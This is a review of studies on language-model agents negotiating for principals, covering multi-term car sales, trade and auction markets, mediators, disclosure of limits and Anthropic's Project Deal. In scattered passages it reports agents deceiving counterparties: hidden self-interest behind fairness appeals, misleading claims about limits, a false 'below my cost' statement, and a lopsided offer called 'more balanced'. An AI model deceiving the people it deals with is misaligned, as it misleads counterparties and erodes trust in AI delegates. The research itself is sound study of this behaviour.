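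How the surplus was split depended mainly on patience. In theory, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of it, and a patient buyer facing a very impatient seller about 91%. With language models, those buyers got 40% and 71%. The split also depended on the provider: buyers averaged 40% of the surplus for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's.

The messages affected the split too. When the researchers allowed only numerical offers, buyers using GPT-5-mini got an average share of 51%, up from 42%, while the split shifted towards sellers for Google's two stronger models. The messages weren't always candid, since some agents appealed to fairness while reasoning privately about their own profit.

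## Agents that are given the counterparty's ranking

Inferring the counterparty's priorities is useful only if the delegate can use them to get a better deal. Researchers can test whether it can by putting the counterparty's ranking in its prompt. A good negotiator would then concede on terms that matter little to its principal and ask for something valuable in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models the counterparty's ranking in simulated car sales. The models understood the ranking but mostly failed to benefit from it.

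### A car sale with ten terms

The Salesforce researchers had a buyer and a seller negotiate the price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each side had a private additive utility function with random weights. Buyers always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one, but the two sides might want the same model or colour. Utility was 0 for the worst contract a side could sign and 1 for its ideal. Walking away was also worth 0, so almost any deal within both sides' limits was better than none.

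An informed agent also gets a summary of the other side's preferences. The summary sorts the terms into critical, important and flexible, and lists the direction or option the other side prefers, but it doesn't include the weights. It comes with advice to demand something for every concession and to offer the other side just enough to accept.

Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, played both sides in 100 trials per condition.

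| Who got the summary | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Joint utility | No deal | Joint utility if no deal counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% | 0.95 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% | 0.97 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% | 0.99 |

Giving only the seller the buyer's ranking raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, though only the buyer's gain was statistically significant. Giving only the buyer the seller's ranking made little difference to either side. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller raised the buyer's utility by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016.

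Informing both sides raised joint utility from 1.096 to 1.148, so the summaries helped the agents find better deals. But the buyer got all of the improvement, and the seller ended up slightly worse off than when neither side was informed.

These averages seem to exclude failed negotiations, because their standard errors are too small for failures to have been counted as zeros. Counting them that way changes the result, as the last column shows. Informing only the seller then barely changes the buyer's average, from 0.57 to 0.56, and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rates are unreliable. In a later experiment, the same model in the same uninformed condition failed to reach a deal in 5% of trials instead of 13%. That gap is nearly as large as the increase from 13% to 22% when the seller was informed, so it's unclear whether informing the seller makes talks more likely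 to fail. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed, and the buyer still gains when failures count as zero.

Cosentino and colleagues argue that a strategic agent would use the other side's ranking to push that side almost down to its walk-away point. That standard is very demanding, because the buyer can still hold out even when the seller knows what the buyer wants. It would be fairer to expect an informed seller to do at least somewhat better than an uninformed one, but the sellers didn't meet either standard.

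### Did the agents understand the summary?

Both models write out their reasoning before each message. Cosentino and colleagues had another language model read this reasoning and list what the agent thought the other side wanted, such as a lower price. A belief counted as correct if it concerned one of the five features with the largest weights in the other side's utility function and got the direction right. The measure covers everything the agent has mentioned up to that point.

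Informed buyers scored above 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, well ahead of uninformed ones. Informed sellers improved more slowly. In one trial, before anyone made an offer, the informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing, its three highest priorities. The buyer also noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in allowance, so it could push for more there.

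This shows that the agents took in the summary, but not that they are good at working out preferences, since the answers were in the prompt. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, though guessing that a buyer wants a lower price doesn't take much insight.

### Measuring what a concession brings in

To see what the agents did with this knowledge, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. They put every term on a scale from 0 to 1. The concession score is

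c = Σ max(0, d × Δ),

where Δ is the change in a term and d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. The sum covers the terms that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Moves against the other side's wishes count as zero. The own-gain score is

g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ,

where the sum covers the agent's own K highest priorities and s is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the agent itself prefers.

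Suppose a seller thinks the buyer wants a luxury interior and a lower price. The seller's own top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in allowance. It could revise its offer in two ways.

| Change to the seller's offer | Concession | Own gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds luxury interior, cuts trade-in allowance from 0.5 to 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.10 |
| Adds luxury interior, cuts price from 0.6 to 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.05 |

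In the first revision, the agent asks for something in return for the interior, while in the second it gives away the interior and some of the price too. Cosentino and colleagues found that when agents made a concession, their own gain was typically near zero or negative. When only one side had the summary, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. With DeepSeek-R1, sellers' own gain was negative in every condition, but buyers' own gain was slightly positive when only the seller had the summary.

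An agent can bargain well and still have a negative own gain. Two sides that start far apart have to make concessions to reach a deal. If price is a priority for both, any price cut by the seller is automatically scored as both a concession and a loss. The measure also scores each offer separately, so it leaves out anything the buyer concedes in return in its next message.

The final contracts are more convincing evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior should have charged more in return, but the average price in these deals was within $1,000 of the average in deals where the buyer gave way. The same pattern appeared when neither side had a summary, so the summaries didn't cause it.

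### The first price

A seller who cares more about price should get a higher price and give way more on other terms. In 123 sedan sales, however, Cosentino and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the final price and either side's price weight. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed.

The researchers take this as a sign that the agents anchor on early numbers and adjust from there, instead of looking for good trades. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the opening price at random, and any two negotiators who tend to split the difference would produce a similar pattern. The instructions may also have contributed, because their example price was $35,000, exactly halfway between the seller's minimum ($25,000) and the buyer's maximum ($45,000).

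### Writing a plan before each offer

Another experiment tried to stop agents from conceding without asking for anything by making both agents complete a short plan before each offer. The plan named a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package that combined the two. In the table, "informed" means that both sides had the summary. The distances are between the two sides' utilities under a deal and their utilities under the nearest Pareto-efficient deal, so lower is better.

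| Condition | No deal, Qwen3-235B | Distance, Qwen3-235B | No deal, DeepSeek-R1 | Distance, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, no plan | 5% | 0.084 | 8% | 0.109 |
| Uninformed, plan | 5% | 0.095 | 7% | 0.120 |
| Informed, no plan | 13% | 0.053 | 11% | 0.074 |
| Informed, plan | 20% | 0.058 | 13% | 0.066 |

The summaries brought deals closer to efficiency with both models, but the plans made no clear difference. The increase in failures from 13% to 20% could be due to chance.

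In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each package was sensible on its own, but together they just moved the allowance back and forth. A plan for a single offer doesn't cover how an agent should respond when the other side answers with a plan of its own.

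Both sides always used the template, so the experiment can't show whether a delegate with a plan would do better against a counterparty without one, which is what a principal choosing a delegate would want to know.

### Poor strategy or too little information

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the agents understand the other side but lack strategy. The summary may instead have been too vague to use. Suppose it lists price and a luxury interior as important to the buyer. If the interior is worth 0.3 to the buyer and the full $25,000 price range is worth 0.6, the buyer would pay up to $12,500 more for the luxury interior. If those values are swapped, the buyer would rather pay the top price for a luxury interior than the bottom price for a standard one. The seller can't tell from the summary which buyer it is facing.

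The advice to offer the other side just enough to accept is even harder to follow, because the agent can't tell from the summary how good a deal must be for the other side to prefer it to walking away. Cosentino and colleagues never gave an agent the exact weights, so their design can't separate the effects of poor strategy from those of coarse information.

The summary's vagueness explains why a seller might charge the wrong amount for a luxury interior, but not why sellers charged almost nothing. They could have asked for a few thousand dollars more and backed down if the buyer refused. The prompts may have discouraged this, since they told agents that making a deal was important and, in later rounds, told them to converge. An agent instructed to hold out might have used the same summary better.

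### Newer models

Both of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones now exist. The closest tests on newer models involve only a price and reveal exact figures instead of a ranking. They can't show whether an agent trades well across several terms, but if an agent does badly in them, coarse information can't be the reason.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over groceries, each against a copy of itself. In some trials, one side knew the other's exact limit, while the other side knew only a range. With every model, the uninformed side got the larger share of the surplus, from 58% to 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got 70% as an uninformed buyer, compared with 52% when both sides knew everything.

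Uninformed agents seem to have done better because they were bolder. An uninformed agent tended to open near the most favourable end of the range, and in about two-thirds of trials its first offer was beyond what the other side could accept. When both sides were informed, this happened in 5 to 7% of trials. Informed agents facing an uninformed one opened more modestly and conceded more. They also made misleading claims about their own limits, but these didn't get them a better price. When agents could exchange only offers and not messages, GPT-5.2 still did better on the uninformed side, though the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half.

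Training can reduce this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as an informed buyer, and the price moved in its favour by about 45% of the surplus. A language model that rated the transcripts also scored it as less honest after the training.

Some newer models can use exact information about a counterparty without special training, at least when it behaves predictably. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models against a simulated counterparty that follows fixed rules based on its price limit, its urgency and how aggressive it is, and measured how far each model fell short of a near-optimal strategy. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of these hidden traits closed only 1% of the gap, but giving it the exact traits closed all of it. For Grok 4.20, the estimate closed 18% and the exact traits closed the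 rest. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either.

The two results may differ because the opponents differed. A program that follows fixed rules is easier to exploit than another language model that opens with an extreme demand and holds to it, and a delegate will often face opponents like that model.

Negotiations over several terms remain difficult for newer models. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro negotiate terms such as rent and lease length without knowing each other's priorities. The agents usually reached agreement but missed trades that would have helped both sides. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards joint gains. Newer models can also make basic errors. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 deals that would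 have left it with a loss, all when it lacked full information about the counterparty.

### A model that doesn't take sides

Using both sides' preferences may be easier for a model that doesn't have to bargain. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, after a pair had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

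They did so 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price, but added other terms the pairs had almost never thought to include. People are also likely to be more open at this stage, because they already have a deal to fall back on and the other side can't use what they say to move the price against them.

People who received a proposal were more satisfied with their final deal, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that difference may come from the extra attention, because the other pairs had no interview and no second chance to improve their deal. The participants were also playing assigned roles, so the model was learning about interests the researchers had written.

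## Disclosing rankings or exact values

Cosentino and colleagues gave their agents a rough ranking of the other side's priorities but never exact numbers, so they couldn't tell whether more detail would have helped. In *Who Should Know What?*, Mete Erdogan and colleagues tested this on ten models by giving agents the other side's exact values, coarse information about the other side, or no information about it. They kept the models, instructions and rules the same. Exact values helped some models and hurt others, including several of the strongest.

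### Three kinds of coarse information

What counts as coarse depends on the setting. In resource trade, two agents hold different amounts of two goods and exchange up to eight messages. Each agent knows both stocks and what a unit of each good is worth to itself. In the coarse version, each agent also knows which good the counterparty values more.

When a buyer and a seller bargain over one item, the coarse form of disclosure confirms that the buyer values the item above the seller's cost, so at least one price would suit both. This differs from a ranking of prices, which would give the agents no new information because every seller prefers a higher price and every buyer a lower one.

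In each auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price without seeing anyone else's. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price. The coarse version discloses only how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost. Neither ranking shows whether a particular buyer values the item above a particular seller's cost.

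Only the trade and auction results therefore compare rankings with exact values.

### One sack for two

In resource trade, an agent's gain is the value to it of what it receives minus the value of what it gives up. If t_A and t_B list the quantities that agents A and B hand over, and v_A and v_B list their values per unit, the gains are

g_A = v_A · (t_B − t_A) and g_B = v_B · (t_A − t_B),

where the dot means multiplying good by good and adding up the results.

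Suppose A has two sacks of flour and one of sugar, and B has one of flour and two of sugar. A values a sack of flour at 5 and a sack of sugar at 95. B values flour at 95 and sugar at 5.

| A gives | A receives | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flour | 1 sugar | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 2 flour | 2 sugar | 180 | 180 | 360 | 100% |
| 1 flour | 2 sugar | 185 | 85 | 270 | 75% |

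Suppose B offers two sacks of sugar for two sacks of flour, and A replies that it will give only one sack of flour for both sacks of sugar. Compared with B's offer, A gains 5 more, B gains 95 less, and the total gain falls by a quarter. Erdogan and colleagues call this an extractive counteroffer because it raises the gain of the agent making it but lowers the other agent's gain and the total.

The extractive deal is still Pareto-efficient, because B has no money to pay A for the second sack of flour. The loss appears only when we add the two agents' values, which the researchers wrote on the same scale, and A's principal has no reason to complain about it.

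To make the extractive counteroffer safely, A needs to know roughly how strong B's preference is. If A knows only that B prefers flour, it can be sure that B gains from trading sugar for an equal quantity of flour, but not from trading two sacks of sugar for one of flour. If B valued a sack of flour at 55 and a sack of sugar at 45, B would lose 35 on that swap and refuse it. The agents' instructions stated that a ranking doesn't reveal which unequal swaps the counterparty would accept.

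In one published example, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made the three swaps in the table. They traded one for one without information, two for two with rankings, and one for two with exact values. The researchers picked this example, but Sonnet's average results went in the opposite direction.

### Results by model

The table shows the agents' total gains, as a share of the maximum, when two or more copies of the same model dealt with each other.

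| Setting | Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

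In trade, the models that did nearly perfectly with rankings did worse with exact values, while those that struggled with rankings improved. Sonnet and Luna apparently needed numbers to find good swaps, even though the rankings already indicated which swaps were good. Exact values also raised both sides' gains for Sonnet and Grok 4.3, regardless of which side had more to gain.

In auctions, nine of the ten models did worse with exact values. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception.

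Real delegates will often face a different model, so the experiments also tested all six pairings of four of the models. Every pairing did worse in auctions with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points. In trade, the effect depended on the pairing. Exact values added 11 to 24 points for Sonnet 5 with Grok 4.3, but lowered results for GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3.7 Flash by about 10 points in markets where one side had more room to extract than the other.

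All the main tests used low reasoning effort. The confidence intervals don't account for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, so the smaller differences could change in a rerun. The agents were also instructed to get as much as possible for themselves and told that equal gains were not a goal, so their extractive behaviour wasn't entirely spontaneous. However, a principal would probably give similar instructions.

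### Who pays for extraction

Suppose A still values flour at 5 and sugar at 95, but B has the mild preference, 55 for flour and 45 for sugar. Trading two sacks of flour for two of sugar gives A a gain of 180 and B a gain of only 20. If B knows A's exact values, it can demand both sacks of flour for one sack of sugar. A would still gain 85, so it may well accept, and B's gain would rise to 65.

In markets built this way, the agent with the milder preference can always extract more from a trade. It gives up less by holding out for a lopsided swap, and its counterparty wants the other good strongly enough to accept bad terms. A principal with a strong preference therefore has the most to lose from revealing its strength.

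The results for GPT-6 Sol fit this. In the 30 markets where B had more room to extract, exact values raised B's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered A's by 22.5%. The average number of extractive counteroffers per negotiation rose from 0.63 to 1.50. But this number alone doesn't predict the outcome, since GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers with exact values and still achieved higher totals.

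### The best offer and the final deal

Because an agent can find an excellent deal and then fail to close it, Erdogan and colleagues score each negotiation twice. Q is the score for the best offer anyone made that would have left both sides better off, and W is the score for the deal they reached. The difference, L = Q − W, is the value they found but didn't get. If A and B discuss two for two but settle on one for two, Q is 100%, W is 75% and L is 25 percentage points.

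In auctions, where there are no offers to compare, Q is the total that would result if every pair that could gain from trading did trade. It stayed above 99% for every model, whether the model had rankings or exact values. So exact values didn't pair the wrong buyers and sellers. The pairs failed to trade because buyers bid too little and sellers asked too much.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's number, they might bid 65 and ask 55, and trade at 60. If both know both numbers, the buyer may bid 45, knowing that the seller would still profit, while the seller asks 75 for the same reason. They then don't trade, and because each auction has only one round, they lose the gain of 40. Such losses were largest where even the least profitable trade offered a wide margin, which gave both sides more to bargain over.

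Bargaining had a similar problem, although the comparison wasn't between a ranking and exact values. Erdogan and colleagues scored prices with a version of the Nash product. If the seller gets a share s of the surplus, the score is 4s(1 − s), so an even split scores 1, a 90 to 10 split scores 0.36, and no deal scores 0. With six messages, exact values raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, and the average score of its best offers from 0.79 to 0.97. But after one agent had proposed a fair price, the agents usually agreed on a very unfair one, and the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, about the score of a 95 to 5 split.

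Seven of the ten models did better with exact values in these six-message negotiations, so Grok's result isn't typical. Exact values can also help an agent check what it is told. In one trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, one agent described a counteroffer as "more balanced" when it would have raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent could see both sets of values and objected, and they settled on a more even deal.

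### What a ranking adds to no information

If B discloses nothing about its preferences, A can see that B has plenty of sugar but not whether B would rather have flour, so A has to ask or make a trial offer. If B discloses that it ranks flour above sugar, A knows that B will benefit from an equal swap and can propose the largest one immediately. In the published example, disclosing the ranking doubled the total gain.

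The two-good markets are about as favourable to rankings as markets can be, because there the rankings also show who should end up with each good. Each agent's two values add up to 100, so an agent that prefers flour values it above 50, and one that prefers sugar values flour below 50. The total is therefore always highest when each side swaps all of the good it has more of.

Agents can also get some of this information by talking. Extending conversations from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's total by 30.6 percentage points when it had no information, but by only 2.8 when it had exact values. Eight of the ten models gained more from the extra messages when they had no information. This test used only six markets and didn't include rankings, but it suggests that a ranking is most useful to a delegate with little time to ask questions.

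### Ten goods

With ten goods, disclosing exact values instead of rankings led to better offers from all ten models and higher totals for all except GPT-6 Sol, whose total hardly changed. GPT-5.1's total rose from 63.8% of the maximum with rankings to 80.4% with exact values, although exact values had lowered its total with two goods.

With ten goods, rankings are no longer enough to determine who should get what. If A values a bottle of olive oil at 30 and knows that B ranks it fourth, A can't tell whether B values it at 10 or at 60, or whether handing it over would raise the total. The simple rule of swapping whatever each side has more of also fails, reaching only 43 to 72% of the maximum. The models also had far more possible exchanges to search, and with exact values they could at least calculate what each exchange was worth to both sides.

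This test covered only six markets, each run with two sets of names for the goods. But most contract negotiations involve closer to ten goods than two, so the near-perfect results with rankings probably won't carry over to them.

### A mediator with exact values

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the total gain. In each of 30 two-good markets, the mediator proposed one exchange, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it.

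With exact values, the mediator's results were close to the maximum. When the same four models negotiated directly, they all did better with rankings than with exact values. So exact values can be very useful for finding a good deal, as long as they are hidden from agents who would use them to demand more. But the mediator also had a different goal from the agents, which may explain part of its success.

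Direct negotiation did better than mediation when only rankings or no information was disclosed. The agents could learn from each other's replies, while the mediator had to make its one proposal using only the information it already had.

The researchers gave the mediator the true values. In practice it would have to ask the delegates, who might lie. In the first flour and sugar example, suppose A values a sack of flour at 5 but reports 100. Each sack then appears to be worth slightly more to A than to B, so the mediator would move as little flour as possible. Because B needs at least one sack to benefit, the mediator would propose one sack of flour for two of sugar. A's true gain rises from 180 to 185, and B's falls from 180 to 85.

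A better mediator can't remove this problem entirely. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that when the two sides have private information, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee both that the result is efficient and that nobody gains by lying.

### What a delegate should reveal

Yang and Nyarko point out that disclosure helps both sides find better deals but puts only the disclosing side at risk of exploitation. When there are only a few goods to trade, letting a delegate reveal its principal's ranking of them looks like a reasonable compromise. A good negotiator can find nearly all the available gains from rankings, and the counterparty can't tell from a ranking alone how lopsided a swap the principal would accept.

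The trade experiment doesn't fully test this advice, because both agents always received the same kind of information. A principal deciding what to reveal also needs to know what happens when only the counterparty learns something. The auction tests partly cover this case. When everyone had the rankings and only the buyers also had the exact values, the sellers' share of the gains fell for all four models tested. The sellers' share rose when only the sellers had the exact values.

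In bargaining, the effect of disclosing an exact value also depends on who makes the offer. With one offer and one reply, a seller that made the offer gained more when it knew the buyer's exact value. When the buyer made the offer and the seller knew this value, the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models. A delegate should therefore be most careful about disclosing exact values when the counterparty is about to make a final offer.

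A ranking can also be unsafe to reveal. The delegate needs to know where "no deal" comes in its principal's ranking, and the interviews in Anthropic's *Project Deal* included questions about prices for much the same reason. But the counterparty shouldn't learn where "no deal" comes. If a buyer would rather pay $500 than walk away, and would rather walk away than pay $501, those preferences are purely ordinal, but they reveal the buyer's exact walk-away point.

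*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured how much surplus a delegate loses by revealing its limit in simulated disputes and sales. The counterparty is a program that, once it learns the delegate's limit, offers exactly that and never improves on it. A delegate that followed fixed rules captured 70% of the surplus a faithful delegate could get. When it added one sentence stating its limit, it captured nothing. Two language models lost about 30% of the available surplus by adding the same sentence. That figure covers only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the model hadn't already revealed the limit.

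These figures are a worst case, because language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. This failure benefited the uninformed hagglers in the previous section's grocery tests. But training can teach models to exploit known limits, so a principal shouldn't rely on their failing to do so.

Language models often disclose their principal's limit when they negotiate. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which did so in 2 to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one disclosed the limit more often than they accepted a deal that violated it. One model asked an internet provider for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and it got $145.

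A principal can forbid disclosure. In a test from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), the owner of a used car asks for $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the delegate not to reveal the minimum or that one exists. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. *Loyal Agents* (2026) instructs delegates more generally to disclose a private fact only if the task requires it, and then to give only the minimum accurate detail.

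Such rules can make a delegate too guarded. When Liu applied a set of safeguards from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* to one small model, the model violated fewer of its duties, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

The word "accurate" in the *Loyal Agents* rule also matters, because a delegate protecting a secret may lie. In one of the bargaining tests by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, offered 25. Sonnet privately worked out that it would make a profit, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26, just under its own valuation of 26.6. Sonnet said that this was below its cost too and ended the talks, so both sides got nothing.

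Some secrets become safe to share once the parties have agreed on a price. Yang and Nyarko give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch. Once the price is set, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller may also want a quick sale. They also cite a procurement experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang, in which suppliers knew which location the buyer valued most. Before the auction, when recommending that location could have driven down the price, 42% of suppliers did so, while 94% of winning suppliers recommended it afterwards. A delegate could settle the price first and reveal more about the other terms later, if its principal can keep the original deal when the second conversation fails.

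### Values that never change

All these experiments gave the agents their principals' values or limits. In the trade markets, each agent knew its own values exactly, those values never changed, and a bundle was always worth the sum of its items' values. Real delegates have estimates from a short interview or a handful of comparisons, and errors in those estimates change the effects of disclosure.

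Errors in a delegate's estimates may not matter much if they preserve the ranking. If A's delegate thinks that its principal values flour at 45 and sugar at 55, instead of 5 and 95, a mediator would still propose two for two. If the delegate has the ranking backwards, both sides appear to want flour equally, so the mediator finds no gain from any swap and the two sides lose a deal worth 360. In its book market, Anthropic found that the delegates' lack of information about their principals did more damage than the way they traded. Experiments in which delegates know their principals' values leave this problem out.

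People may also change their minds as they negotiate. Yang and Nyarko describe an earlier program, tested in 1997, that asked both sides for numerical preferences before the talks and used them afterwards to suggest better deals. Of the 14 pairs that made an inefficient deal and reached this stage, only three improved on it. Participants said their preferences had shifted during the negotiation, so the suggestions no longer appealed to them. Yang and Nyarko instead interviewed people after the deal, when they could state their current preferences.

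## Two marketplaces with human principals

Most of the delegates described so far bargained for principals whose values the researchers had made up. Anthropic has run two markets in which delegates found out what real people wanted and then traded real goods for them. People sold their belongings for money in *Project Deal* and exchanged books in *Project Swap*. The delegates made many sensible trades in both, and the stronger language model did better than the weaker one. It is less clear that the people it represented ended up happier.

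### One market, run four times

For *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave each of the 69 employees a budget of $100. They received it afterwards as a gift card, plus what their delegate had earned and minus what it had spent. The delegates got turns at random in the Slack channel and haggled in ordinary English, with no protocol limiting their offers.

Anthropic ran this market four times at once, with the same people, goods and interviews. In two runs, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods. Participants could watch two of the runs, but they didn't know which run was real or how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey about all four.

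In the real run, the delegates closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Each deal involved two people, so the average participant took part in five or six.

One delegate, whose principal wanted a bicycle, announced that it had up to $100 to spend on one. Another offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs and asked for about $75. The buyer's delegate proposed $55, and they settled on $65. Announcing the $100 limit could have cost the buyer money. Everyone had the same budget, so the number was no secret, but the post also revealed that the buyer might spend all of it on one item. The seller's delegate didn't try to take advantage of this.

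### What the stronger model gained

The table shows how much better people did with Opus than with Haiku, by Anthropic's estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
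| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The estimate for deals compares each person's results across the two mixed runs. Each person had the same things to sell in both runs, so differences in how attractive people's items were can't explain the result. The price estimates compare the same item across runs.

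A simpler comparison gives a similar result. In the two mixed runs, Opus and Haiku each sold the same 44 items once, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The difference was much larger for some items. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several delegates bid. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for the folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

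The median price in this market was $12 and the mean about $20, so a few dollars mattered. Someone who made the average number of sales and purchases would have been about $14 better off with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic notes that, because buyers and sellers weren't paired at random, the price estimates may be too high if Opus did better partly by finding better trading partners.

The raw averages exaggerate the effect. Items cost $24.18 on average when an Opus delegate sold to a Haiku delegate, and $18.63 when Opus traded with Opus. The gap is $5.55, but according to the table, replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer should raise the price by only $2.45. The rest is probably due to differences in which items sold in each pairing.

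These gains came largely at other participants' expense. A higher price helps the seller as much as it hurts the buyer, so it adds nothing to the joint gain in dollars. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only 23 cents.

The extra deals may also be partly a transfer, since an Opus delegate that gets to a buyer first takes a sale that a Haiku delegate might have made. The four runs produced 782 deals. The real run had 186, and the other three, two of which included Haiku delegates, averaged about 199. These totals give no sign that a market of strong models trades more than a mixed one, but they don't show whether the strong-model market's goods ended up with people who wanted them more.

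So an individual has a good reason to pay for a better model to act for them, but most of the measured benefit would disappear if everyone had one.

### Seventeen against eleven

Prices and deal counts are cardinal measures that don't measure whether people wanted what they got, so Anthropic also asked participants to rank their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. These ordinal rankings are the experiment's most direct evidence of what the principals preferred.

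Twenty-eight respondents had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them ranked the Opus bundle higher, and eleven the Haiku bundle.

If people were equally likely to prefer either bundle, the expected split would be 14 to 14, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, so 17 is just over one standard deviation above the average. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, would occur 34.5% of the time by chance. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

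The survey was too small to show that the bundles were equally good. If 61% of all people in this position preferred the Opus bundle, as in the sample, a survey of 28 people would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 people who had used both models, far more than the experiment had. The 28 answers are compatible with a true share from about 42%, which would mean that most people prefer Haiku's bundle, to about 76%.

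The satisfaction scores are similarly imprecise. The estimated benefit of Opus was 0.22 points on the seven-point scale, but its p-value implies a range from a loss of about 0.3 to a gain of about 0.7. The top of that range is almost as large as the satisfaction gain Yang and Nyarko measured when GPT-4.1, acting as a neutral third party, improved people's deals.

### Whether people failed to notice

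Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. It adds that if some people have better agents than others in real markets, those with worse agents might not realise they are at a disadvantage.

Participants in *Project Deal* could notice differences between outcomes much more easily than most principals could, because they saw the results of all four runs side by side. Someone who sends a delegate into a real market sees only one result. The owner of the folding bike would have no way of knowing that the bike that sold for $38 could have sold for $65. If a difference is hard to see when all the bundles are on one page, it will be even harder to see from one bundle alone.

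But the eleven people who preferred their Haiku bundle may have had good reason to, since the bundles differed in goods as well as prices. Someone who loved the lamp Haiku bought and only liked a slightly cheaper one from Opus would be right to rank the Haiku bundle first. A typical price advantage of $14 could easily matter less than which of several hundred items a delegate bought.

These explanations call for different remedies. If people overlook losses they would care about, they need better information, such as what similar items sold for. If price is a minor part of what they care about, the problem lies in measuring delegates by price. The survey can't distinguish between the two explanations. Asking people to compare two bundles with identical goods and different prices would test the first. Comparing different goods at equal prices would show how much the choice of goods matters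 to them.

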